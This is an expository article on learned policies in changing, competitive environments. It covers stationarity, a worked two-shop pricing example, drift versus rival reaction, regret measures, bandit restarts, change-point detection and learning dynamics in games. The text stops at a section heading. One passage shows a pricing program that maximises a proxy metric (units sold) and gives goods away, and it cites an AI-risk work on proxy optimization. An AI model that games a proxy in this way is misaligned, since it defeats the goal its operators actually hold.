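# Learned policies in strategic environments: drift, reacting rivals, gamed metrics and the case for causal models

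## What a learned policy assumes about its environment

In machine learning and decision theory, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A card player's habits are a policy, and so is a program that sets hotel room prices each morning from the date and the number of rooms left. A person or program derives a learned policy from data or from trial and error, and the policy works as long as the process that produced that experience stays the same. In competition, that process often changes because conditions shift, rivals respond, and people game the metrics used to judge success. Economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have all studied these failures, sometimes in different terms.

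### How agents learn policies

The simplest way to learn a policy is from records. A firm uses its past prices and sales to estimate a demand curve (how many units it will sell at each price), then charges the most profitable price on that curve. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, report that many firms price this way, often without modelling their competitors. "Misspecified" in the title refers to that omission.

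Reinforcement learning replaces the archive with a loop. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) describe this loop in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning). The agent observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, and the loop repeats. The first policy often picks actions at random. The algorithm tries to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards.

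An agent that produces its own data must sometimes try actions that look worse, or it will never find out whether they are. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) describe virtually any good pricing algorithm as having three parts, which are this kind of exploration, estimating demand and exploiting the estimate.

When the task is a game, a policy can gain experience through self-play, which means training against copies of itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, and Gerald Tesauro used it for backgammon in the 1990s. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that some researchers use the term more loosely, for training against opponents that run the same learning algorithm but have their own policies. In either sense, the policy trains only against opponents that learned the way it did, and other opponents may play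 quite differently.

### Stationarity in the Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of the reinforcement-learning loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s' | s, a) and a reward function R(s, a, s'). The transition function gives the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action.

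This definition makes two separate assumptions that are easy to confuse. The Markov property means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Stationarity means that T and R do not change over time, so an action taken in a given state always has the same probability of leading to each outcome and always earns the same reward for that outcome.

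Stationarity does not exclude chance. A roulette wheel is stationary as long as nobody tampers with it. Nor does it exclude regular change that the agent can observe. If a toy shop sells more in December, the modeller can make the month part of the state, and T and R are again the same every year. This repair works only for changes that somebody foresaw and that the agent can see coming. (Usage varies a little. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, a "non-stationary" game is one in which policies and rewards may depend on the number of the step, which is a milder thing than rules that change without notice.)

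Stationarity lets a learner rely on averages of past experience. Suppose that over the past year a shop has lost two customers a week when it raised its price by 1. If the environment is stationary, the owner can expect the same rise to lose two customers next week. Otherwise, the average may no longer hold. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which everything changes chaotically, past experience is irrelevant and learning is impossible. Most real environments are far less chaotic, and an agent can still learn in them, but its designers have to deal with the change explicitly.

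### Several players

An MDP has one decision-maker. Shapley (1953) introduced the version with several, called a Markov game or stochastic game, in *Stochastic Games*. Each player has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and both the rewards and the next state depend on all the players' simultaneous actions. The Markov game reduces to an MDP if there is only one player, and to an ordinary game that a table of payoffs can describe if there is only one state.

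A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the two-player stochastic version Raghavan describes, the first player receives a payment from the second at each stage, and their two choices also determine which game they play next. Checkers is zero-sum, but competition between shops usually is not, since both can do better if both raise their prices.

Suppose every player but one follows a stationary policy, meaning a fixed rule from states to actions. The remaining player then faces an ordinary MDP, as *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) explains, because the others' policies become part of the transition function T and the reward function R. An optimal policy in that MDP is a best response, meaning a policy that earns the most reward against the other players' policies.

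In a game, assuming stationarity means assuming that neither the rules nor the other players' policies change. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) formalize the effect of a change in those policies. J(π, ρ) is the return a player can expect from policy π when the others follow policies ρ. If the others update from ρ to ρ', then J(π, ρ) and J(π, ρ') will generally differ, even though the player's own policy and the rules are the same. The guarantees of standard single-agent learning algorithms then no longer hold. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but only until the opponent notices and changes strategy.

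A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). Shapley proved that two-player zero-sum stochastic games have an equilibrium in stationary policies, and Fink later extended the result to games with more players and without the zero-sum condition, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

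An equilibrium is attractive for a learner because it restores stationarity. If everyone is at it, nobody has a reason to move. But players who learn are not guaranteed to reach one. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove an impossibility result for every adjustment process that meets a short list of basic requirements. They conclude that Nash equilibria give an incomplete description of how agents may behave in the long run.

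### Two shops

A small market with numbers makes all this easier to check. Two shops sell similar goods and have no costs. When a shop charges p and its rival charges r, the shop sells

q = 12 - 2p + r

units a week. If it raises its price by 1 it loses two sales, and one of them goes to the rival. Economists use this form of demand a great deal. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, call it a textbook Bertrand duopoly, that is, a market in which two firms compete by setting prices. Baek and colleagues write it with general coefficients and require, as here, that a shop's own price affect its sales more than its rival's price does.

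The shop's weekly takings are p(12 - 2p + r). For a given r this expression rises with p, peaks and falls again. The peak lies where the derivative, 12 - 4p + r, equals zero, so the best response is

p = (12 + r)/4.

At equilibrium, each shop's price is the best response to the other's. The shops are identical, so p = r, which gives 4p = 12 + p and a price of 4. Each shop then sells 8 units and earns 32.

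Each shop would earn more, 36, if both charged 6. But the best response to a rival at 6 is 4.5, which brings in 40.5 and leaves the rival with 27, so each shop has a reason to undercut.

| Shop's price | Rival's price | Shop sells | Shop earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 40.5 | 27 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 50 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 6.25 | 31.25 | 36.125 |

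Suppose one shop learns its price from records of a period when the rival charged 8. The owner tried a price of 4 and sold 12 units, then tried 6 and sold 8. The straight line through those points is q = 20 - 2p, which is exactly right when the rival charges 8. Wu and Zeevi call a seller who fits demand to its own price alone oblivious. The best price on this line is 5, with 10 units sold and takings of 50. A reinforcement learner that experimented against the same rival for long enough would also end up at 5.

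But when the first shop charges 5, the rival charging 8 sells only one unit and earns 8. The rival's best response is to charge (12 + 5)/4 = 4.25, which raises its earnings to 36.125. The first shop then sells 6.25 units and earns 31.25. Its owner expected 50, and the shop now earns slightly less than it would have at equilibrium.

More data would not have helped, because the estimate contained no error. A better price would have helped only a little. Against a rival charging 4.25, the best price is about 4.06, which earns about 33.01, so the shop loses less than 2 by charging the wrong price (learning theorists call this shortfall regret). The other 17 or so of the missing takings could not have been earned at any price once the rival had moved. If the two shops kept responding to each other in turn, each new price would be a quarter as far from 4 as the price it responded to: 8, 5, 4.25,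 4.06 and so on. Prices converge in this market because the best-response lines are shallow, but play in other games may not converge.

A shop trained in self-play, with each copy best-responding to the other, would have arrived at 4. Against the rival at 8, it would have earned 48, 2 less than the best response would have earned. Against a rival that best-responds to it, it would have earned 32.

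### Drift, reaction and gamed metrics

The learned price of 5 failed because the rival responded to it. Stationarity can also fail without a rival, and a learner can make a related error even when neither demand nor the rival changes.

Drift is change in the environment that would have happened whatever the agent did. Suppose both shops charge 4 when a new bypass takes traffic away from the street, and the 12 in the demand equation falls to 10. This is drift because the bypass would have opened whatever price the shop had charged. With the rival still at 4, the shop now sells 6 units and earns 24. Its best price has fallen to 3.5, which would earn 24.5.

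Reaction is change that the agent's own policy or actions cause, such as the rival's cut from 8 to 4.25. Maisonhaute and colleagues similarly distinguish change that comes from the environment itself from change that comes from other agents as they learn. A shop's own sales figures may not show which kind of change it faces. After the rival's cut, the shop's demand line is q = 16.25 - 2p, but a general fall in demand of 3.75, with the rival still at 8, would have produced the same line. The difference matters for what the shop does next, because a rival who reacts will also react to the correction. It also matters for theory, because research on changing environments commonly assumes that the total amount of change grows more slowly than time. Wu and Zeevi point out that this assumption does not suit competitors who may keep responding to one another indefinitely.

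The remaining failure concerns the score, which may be a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Suppose the owner of one shop wants high takings but judges her pricing program by units sold, which she can count every evening. In her records, weeks with more units sold always had higher takings, because the shop's price p was always the best response to its rival's price r. At a best response 12 + r equals 4p, so units sold come to 2p and takings to 2p², which is half the square of the units. She now sets the program to maximise units. It cuts the price to zero and, against a rival charging 4, the shop gives away 16 units and takes in nothing.

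The demand equation stayed the same in this example. The relation between units and takings held because the shop had been setting prices to increase takings, and it broke when the shop began setting them to sell more units. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target, in some reference set of cases, does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy also does best on the target. The same passage rightly adds that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimized.

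The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which in Marilyn Strathern's wording holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Charles Goodhart's own remark was about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers relied on them for control.

People can also manipulate the measure directly. Without changing the price, a sales assistant whose bonus depends on units sold can ring up a dozen purchases for a friend who returns them the next morning. This raises her count without increasing the shop's takings.

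## Environments that drift and environments that react

The bypass and the rival's price cut both took customers from the shop, but only the price cut depended on what the shop charged. To distinguish the two kinds of change, we can imagine running the same weeks again with different shop prices before week 10, while everything outside the shop starts out as it did before, down to the result of every coin toss. If every price the shop could charge in week 10 would earn what it would have earned the first time, the environment has only drifted. If some prices would earn more or less, it has reacted.

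Learning theorists draw nearly the same line with formulas. Their field is online learning, the study of repeated choice with few or no assumptions about where the rewards come from, and they call whatever sets the rewards the adversary, even when it is the weather. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, suppose that the adversary writes down a reward function for every round before play begins. It can still respond to the player, because the function for round t may take the player's whole history as its input. In terms of rewards (they use losses, which makes no difference), the player receives

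uₜ(a₁, a₂, …, aₜ)

in round t, where aₜ is the action in that round. An adversary is oblivious if uₜ depends on aₜ alone. An adaptive adversary may let it depend on earlier actions as well. An m-memory-bounded adversary uses only aₜ and the m actions before it. Drift is then an oblivious adversary whose reward functions change over time.

### Hard cases

A change in a rival's behaviour can be drift. Suppose the owner of the other shop cuts her price from 8 to 4.25 because she is retiring and wants to clear her shelves. The cut costs the first shop as much as a best response would have, but it is drift because she would have made it whatever the first shop charged. If she would have cut to 6 anyway and went down to 4.25 because the first shop was charging 5, the cut from 8 to 6 is drift and the rest is reaction.

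A rival can also react without observing the first shop's price. Suppose her program adjusts only to its own sales. Those sales depend on the first shop's price, so a different price there would have led her program to set different prices. An environment can also react when there is no rival. Customers who stock up during a sale buy less the week after, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari give the cost of switching from one action to another as an example of a 1-memory-bounded adversary.

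The formal and everyday distinctions can disagree, depending on when the rival responds. If the rival sees the shop's price at nine and responds by five past, the shop's takings for the day depend on that day's price alone. The rival is then formally an oblivious adversary, even though the shop's price caused the rival's. This case is easy for a learner because the reward it records for each price already includes the effect of the rival's response. Learning is harder when the rival responds after the learner has recorded the reward.

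### External, dynamic and policy regret

Regret is the learner's shortfall relative to a benchmark, so it depends on which benchmark is chosen. In the formulas below, the sums run over T rounds, and T no longer means the transition function.

External regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Dynamic regret = Σ maxₐ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

Policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

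External regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the best single action, holding fixed the history that shaped the rewards. Dynamic regret, which researchers use mainly for drift, compares it with the total from taking the best action in each round. Policy regret also uses the best single action, but counts the rewards the adversary would have given had the learner taken that action from the start. External and policy regret are equal against an oblivious adversary. Other versions include swap regret, which matters when rivals learn. Theorists count a learner as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

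The bypass example shows the difference between external and dynamic regret. Suppose the bypass opens halfway through the year and the rival charges 4 throughout. The best price is 4 in the first half and 3.5 in the second, which earns 28.25 a week on average. The best single price for the whole year is 3.75, which earns 28.125. A shop that charged 3.75 all year would have no external regret and a dynamic regret of 0.125 a week. The gap is small because prices near the best one earn almost as much, but it persists if such changes keep coming.

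### Why dynamic regret needs a limit on change

Suppose that every week a coin toss decides which of two prices earns 1 and which earns 0. Any algorithm then earns 1 in half the weeks on average. The benchmark for dynamic regret earns 1 every week, so expected dynamic regret over T weeks is T/2. External regret can still be low, since any single price also earns 1 in about half the weeks.

Some limit on change is therefore necessary. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total change in bandit problems, where the learner sees only the reward of the action, or arm, it chose. They take the largest change in any arm's expected reward between each round and the next, and require these changes to add up to no more than a variation budget V. The changes can come as a few shocks or as many small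 steps.

With K arms, the lowest dynamic regret that any policy can guarantee is of order

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to a factor that is logarithmic in K. If V stays fixed as T grows, regret is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T when rewards are stationary. If V grows in proportion to T, regret does too, and no learner can keep up. Leaving out constants and the number of arms, a budget of 1 over a million rounds gives a regret of 10,000, and a budget of 1,000 gives 100,000.

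The exponents come from a trade-off the adversary faces. Suppose it divides time into batches of length Δ and, in each batch, picks one arm at random to have mean reward ½ + ε while the others have mean ½. If ε is about 1/√Δ, the batch ends before the learner can reliably tell the better arm from a lucky one. The learner then loses about εΔ = √Δ per batch, or T/√Δ in total. Shorter batches increase this loss but also use more variation, about εT/Δ. Setting that variation equal to V gives a Δ of about (T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of about V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

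### Restarts

The algorithm with which Besbes and colleagues nearly reach this rate discards everything it has learned at regular intervals. It is called Rexp3, and it restarts an older algorithm, Exp3, as follows:

1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
2. Draw an arm, mostly in proportion to the weights, but with a small share of the probability spread evenly so that no arm goes untried.
3. Divide the reward by the probability of having drawn that arm. This compensates for arms that come up rarely.
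4. Multiply the arm's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the result, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, set all weights back to 1.

Old observations reduce the noise in an estimate but bias it if the rewards have since changed. The restart interval sets the balance between noise and bias. For two arms, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 3, the formula gives a restart about every 157 rounds.

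In simulations with two arms whose rewards rose and fell in sine waves, the regret of Rexp3 grew roughly as T^0.70 when the variation budget was fixed, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. When the budget grew as the square root of T, the measured exponent was 0.92, against a predicted 0.83. Besbes and colleagues take these results as support for their formula. The results confirm that more variation makes regret grow faster, but they match the predicted exponents less well.

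Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that periodic resets, a sliding window of recent data and gradual discounting of old data all achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget. Choosing how fast to discount is harder, because the right restart interval for Rexp3 depends on the budget V, which a shopkeeper is unlikely to know. One remedy is to let a second bandit algorithm choose the window length. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) reports a simulation in which an algorithm that does this, BOB, had much lower regret than a plain sliding window when the budget was unknown.

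### Detecting a change

A learner can also keep its data until there is evidence that something has changed. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) built a detector that needs only the total reward from each training episode. It averages the last eight episodes and computes a running measure of how sharply this average moves from one episode to the next. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ten latest values of the measure with earlier ones. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. With the paper's settings, the detector raises an alarm only when the statistic exceeds about 0.92, which requires that the two samples hardly overlap.

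The researchers tried it on two cooperating agents. One saw the colour of the target landmark and sent a message to the other, which had to move there. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed which landmark earned the reward. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Detector | Episodes until first alarm after the change | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after detection |
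|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Without the measure of movement | 104 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Raw rewards only | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |

The version in the second row had the shortest delay, but it raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed, so it would probably have raised one within 104 episodes of the midpoint anyway. The full version gave a false alarm only about once in 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 is much better evidence that it detected the change. Results were similar when the experimenters changed the colours of the landmarks instead. However, there were only three runs, and the delay varied widely between them (standard deviation 196).

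The experimenters scheduled both changes in advance, so this was drift. In a market, the detector could not tell drift from reaction.

### Learning without knowing how much the opponent changes

A learner can settle for a less demanding benchmark instead of tracking every change. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum Markov games in which the learner never sees the opponent's actions. Tian and colleagues had earlier shown that any guarantee on external regret in this setting must worsen exponentially with episode length. They instead used the Nash value as the benchmark, which is what the learner could secure against the worst possible opponent. Their algorithm fell short of this value by at most order N^(2/3) after N episodes. The guarantee was no better when the opponent never changed policy, although √N is achievable in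 that case even for external regret.

Liu and colleagues use as their benchmark the Nash value of a restricted game, in which the opponent may choose only among the policies it actually played. If the opponent has one fixed policy, this is the value of the best response to it. Their algorithm divides the visits to each state into epochs, each longer than the last by a fixed proportion, and starts a new bandit algorithm in every epoch. A small proportion means frequent restarts, which suit an opponent that changes policy often, while a large one suits a steady opponent. Because the type of opponent is unknown, an outer procedure restarts the whole algorithm with a new proportion when there are signs of change. A separate mechanism checks for rare switches of policy.

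Over N episodes, the regret is at most on the order of the smaller of √N + (CN)^(1/3) and √(LN), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the game. C measures how much the opponent's policies vary, and L is the number of switches. Over a million episodes, the bound is on the order of 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 3,000 for one that switches nine times, and 10,000 in the worst case.

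So regret stays sublinear even if the opponent changes constantly. This does not conflict with the coin-toss example, because the learner is no longer compared with the best policy for each episode. Liu and colleagues note that algorithms built for stronger benchmarks have regret bounds that become linear in the worst case. Their benchmark also takes the opponent's policies as given, so it does not account for what the opponent would have done against a different learner.

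### Tit-for-tat

Leaving this out can lead to much lower payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose they play repeatedly and the opponent uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the player's previous move.

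Over 100 rounds, a player who always defected earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The opponent cooperated once and then defected 99 times. Against those same moves, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the defector's external regret is zero. But if the player had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the player would have earned 300. The policy regret is therefore 196, or about 2 a round.

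Any learner with sublinear external regret must cooperate in a vanishing share of rounds, so against tit-for-tat it earns about 1 a round. Whenever it cooperates, defecting would have earned at least 1 more against the same move by the opponent, so its external regret is at least the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Always cooperating is the better of the two fixed actions against tit-for-tat, but it has an external regret of 200 over 100 rounds.

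*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that policy regret and external regret can be incompatible. In its example, a player whose previous two actions were the same earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the previous two actions differed, the player earns nothing whatever it does. Repeating one action forever is best and earns ½ a round. But its external regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, because the benchmark earns 1 for a switch in every round, even though a player who made those switches would soon earn nothing.

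They argue that such conflicts may not arise in practice when the opponent is pursuing its own interests. If both players use algorithms that have low external regret and are stable (a change in the opponent's last few moves alters their behaviour only slightly), both also have low policy regret. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners would end up defecting, and neither would gain by cooperating with an opponent who defects regardless. The result is reassuring only if the opponent is a learner of this type. Tit-for-tat is not one, and an opponent who understands such a learner may be able to steer its behaviour.

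### What bounded memory makes possible

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. In their proof, some action y has a positive probability p of being the learner's first move. The adversary gives a reward of 0 in every later round if the first move was y, and 1 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner therefore loses about pT in reward on average compared with a player who sticks to some other action. Nothing it learns can help, because only its first move affects its later rewards. Its external regret is still zero, because all actions earn the same reward in any given round.

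The adversary in this proof never stops punishing a past action. If it responds only to the learner's last m actions, a simple change to an ordinary bandit algorithm can achieve sublinear policy regret. The learner groups the rounds into batches of length τ, repeats one action throughout each batch, and passes only the average reward to the algorithm. Against tit-for-tat with batches of ten, a batch of cooperation averages 3 after cooperation and 2.7 after defection. A batch of defection averages 1.4 after cooperation and 1 after defection, so the algorithm can now learn that cooperating yields a higher reward.

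The general proof follows the same reasoning. Only the first m rounds of each batch of τ rounds depend on earlier batches, which adds at most mT/τ to the regret. Having fewer decisions to learn from adds about √(Tτ) if the original algorithm has regret of order √T. Longer batches reduce the first term and increase the second. The two balance when τ is about T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). More generally, an algorithm with regret of order T^q yields policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)). For bandit problems with a continuous range of actions and convex losses, Arora, Dekel and Tewari obtain T^(4/5). The learner does not need to know m, though the bound grows in proportion to m + 1.

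They did not know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, showed that it is, up to logarithmic factors, even when the past matters only through a cost for switching actions. In their construction, one action is always slightly better, but the rewards of all actions rise and fall together along a random path. A player who sees only the chosen action's reward must switch to compare actions, and each switch incurs the cost. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, had earlier obtained the rate for losses that can drift without a fixed bound. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since found the exact order for switching costs, which is lower than T^(2/3) by a logarithmic factor, so simple batches are slightly worse than optimal.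 Gan's algorithm improves on them by switching at random moments within a batch and giving more weight to observations close to a switch.

### What retraining cures

Retraining on fresh data works well against slow drift. A shop that re-estimates its demand after the bypass opens will find the new best price of 3.5, and its only loss is the earnings it misses while collecting the data. If conditions change again before it has enough data, retraining will not catch up.

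Retraining helps less against a rival who reacts. The shop that was earning 31.25 a week at a price of 5 lowers its price to 4.06 after retraining, which would earn it 33.01 a week if the rival stayed at 4.25. If the rival best-responds with a week's delay, the shop then earns 32.06, and further rounds of retraining bring its weekly takings to the equilibrium level of 32.

At that point the shop has no external regret, but it could do a little better. Once the rival has responded to a steady price p, the shop earns p(15 - 1.75p), which peaks at 32.14 when the price is about 4.29. Retraining has recovered 0.75 of the 0.89 a week that the shop was missing at a price of 5. The program won't find the remaining 0.14 in fresh data if it judges each price by its first week, because in the first week at 4.29, with the rival still at 4, the shop earns only 31.84. The program would have to hold the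 price for longer, as in the batches above, to see takings rise.

The same mistake reduces the learner's payoff far more against tit-for-tat. If a learner that has been defecting cooperates for one round, it earns 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. If it then defects again in the next round, it earns 5 and attributes the 5 to defection.

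## Rivals who learn and rivals who steer a learner

Tit-for-tat responds to the learner by a fixed rule, but many opponents are learning too and change their rules as they play. Each player's data then come from someone who is adapting to that player. A rival may also know how the learner updates and choose its moves to steer those updates.

### Best responses that never settle

In the market with two shops, players who keep best-responding to each other soon reach the equilibrium price of 4, but in rock-paper-scissors their moves cycle. Suppose Ann opens with rock and Bob with scissors, and each then plays the move that would have beaten the other's last one.

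| Round | Ann | Bob | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | scissors | Ann |
| 2 | rock | paper | Bob |
| 3 | scissors | paper | Ann |
| 4 | scissors | rock | Bob |
| 5 | paper | rock | Ann |
| 6 | paper | scissors | Bob |

Round 7 repeats round 1. Over the six rounds, each player uses every move twice, so their average play matches the equilibrium. But anyone who knew the rule could beat either of them every time.

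Ann's external regret is zero, since any single move would have won twice, lost twice and tied twice. She could still have done better. In the two rounds when she played rock, Bob played scissors once and paper once, so scissors would have earned her a tie and a win. Swap regret is the most a learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions, using the same replacement every time it took that action. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, Ann's swap regret is 3.

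*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a version of the game in which each player loses 6 for a tie. Ann and Bob now have no swap regret either, because switching would sometimes produce a tie. They average 0 a round because they never tie, which is better than at the Nash equilibrium, where the players randomize independently, tie a third of the time and average −2.

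Their joint play is a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator drew one of the six pairs at random and told each player only their own move, neither would want to play anything else. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that each player prefer following the mediator to committing to one fixed move in advance. As Hartline explains, average joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria when every player's swap regret per round vanishes, and the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria when every player's external regret per round vanishes. Neither result requires the players' current strategies to converge.

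### Multiplicative weights in matching pennies

A player who adjusts gradually can also move away from equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium both show heads half the time.

Suppose both players use multiplicative weights, the full-information counterpart of the Exp3 algorithm. Each player keeps one weight each for heads and tails, and chooses between them with probabilities proportional to those weights. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by 2 raised to the power of that action's expected payoff against the other player's current mix.

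The matcher starts with weights of 2 on heads and 1 on tails, so it shows heads two thirds of the time. The rival starts with equal weights. Heads earns the rival −1/3 on average and tails earns it 1/3, so its weights become 0.79 and 1.26, and in round 2 it shows heads 39% of the time. While the rival's mix is even, heads and tails earn the matcher the same, so the matcher doesn't move towards tails until round 3. By then the rival has moved further towards tails.

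| Round | Matcher's chance of heads | Rival's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 28% |
| 5 | 28% | 26% |
| 7 | 13% | 63% |
| 9 | 34% | 92% |
| 11 | 85% | 93% |
| 13 | 98% | 58% |

The swings grow because each player responds to a mix that the other is already changing. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, studied players who use fixed learning rates and respond to the actions their opponents actually draw. They proved that the strategies move away from equilibrium and that, in the limit, the players use pure strategies (such as always showing heads) with probability 1. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights does not stay near the equilibrium.

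Average play can still approach equilibrium. The matcher's weight on heads grows relative to tails when the rival shows heads more than half the time, and shrinks when the rival shows heads less than half the time. So if the matcher's mix returns to an earlier value, the rival must have shown heads half the time on average in between.

The general argument uses external regret. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff in a zero-sum game, and let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies over T rounds. If neither player's regret exceeds R, the first player's total payoff is at least T · maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − R. Since the second player has low regret too, the same total is at most T · min_y u(x̄, y) + R. Therefore

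maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y) ≤ 2R/T.

The left side is zero only if the averages form an equilibrium. Hartline bounds the regret of multiplicative weights by 2√(ln k / T) per round, for k actions, T rounds, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a learning rate chosen to suit T. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.017.

When learning is used to compute an equilibrium, the average strategy can be taken as the answer. But in a live game players act on their current strategies, so an opponent in round 13 faces a matcher who almost always shows heads.

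### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to how often the other has played each action so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, though players may still repeat the same action in long runs. In other games, the frequencies may not converge. In 1964 Shapley constructed a game with three actions for each player in which the runs grow so quickly that the frequencies keep cycling.

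The guarantee also requires both players to follow the rule. Hartline describes the one-player version, follow the leader, which always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. If there are two actions, an opponent who can predict the choice can make that action earn nothing and the other earn 1. The learner then earns nothing in any round, while either fixed action would have earned 1 in about half of them. Such an opponent can do the same to any deterministic rule, so an algorithm has to randomize to keep its external regret low against one.

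### Making current play converge

Gradient methods, like multiplicative weights, can move players away from equilibrium. Suppose one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the first receives xy from the second. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player moves by η times the slope of their own payoff, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx. Each round multiplies their distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), an increase of about 12% when η is 0.5.

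In the extra-gradient method, the players take this step only as a trial. They work out the slopes at the trial point, then return to where they started and take the real step with those slopes. Each round now multiplies the distance by √(1 − η² + η⁴), a fall of 10% for the same η. The optimistic gradient method avoids the trial step by using twice the latest slope minus the previous one to anticipate where the opponent is heading.

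*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) traces these methods to work by Korpelevich in 1976 and Popov in 1980, and reports that both make current play converge in zero-sum games. Researchers have since proved convergence for some other classes of games, including potential games, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing strategy. Current play can converge more slowly than the average. For extra-gradient, *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives a rate of 1/√T for current play and 1/T for the average. Ignoring constants, current play would take 10,000 rounds to come within 0.01 of equilibrium, while the average would take 100.

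No method of this kind is likely to work quickly in every game, because computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in the worst case even for someone who knows all the payoffs. Cycles also occur in practice. Hartline notes that the bids of regular participants in online advertising auctions often cycle and appear to be generated by algorithms.

### The value of committing first

Now suppose one player, called the optimizer, has stopped learning and plans against the other's learning rule. Its payoff is usually compared with the Stackelberg value, the highest payoff a leader can get by committing to a strategy, possibly mixed, before a follower best-responds to it. The definition assumes that an indifferent follower picks the action the leader prefers. The Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium value in a zero-sum game, and in other games it is at least as high as the leader's payoff in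 any Nash equilibrium.

In the pricing example, the leader does best by committing to the steady price from the previous section, about 4.29 (exactly 30/7). It then earns about 32.14, compared with 32 in equilibrium. The follower charges about 4.07 and earns about 33.15, so it gains more than the leader. The leader's higher price gives the follower more customers, and the follower can then undercut the leader.

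### How an optimizer can beat a learner that follows averages

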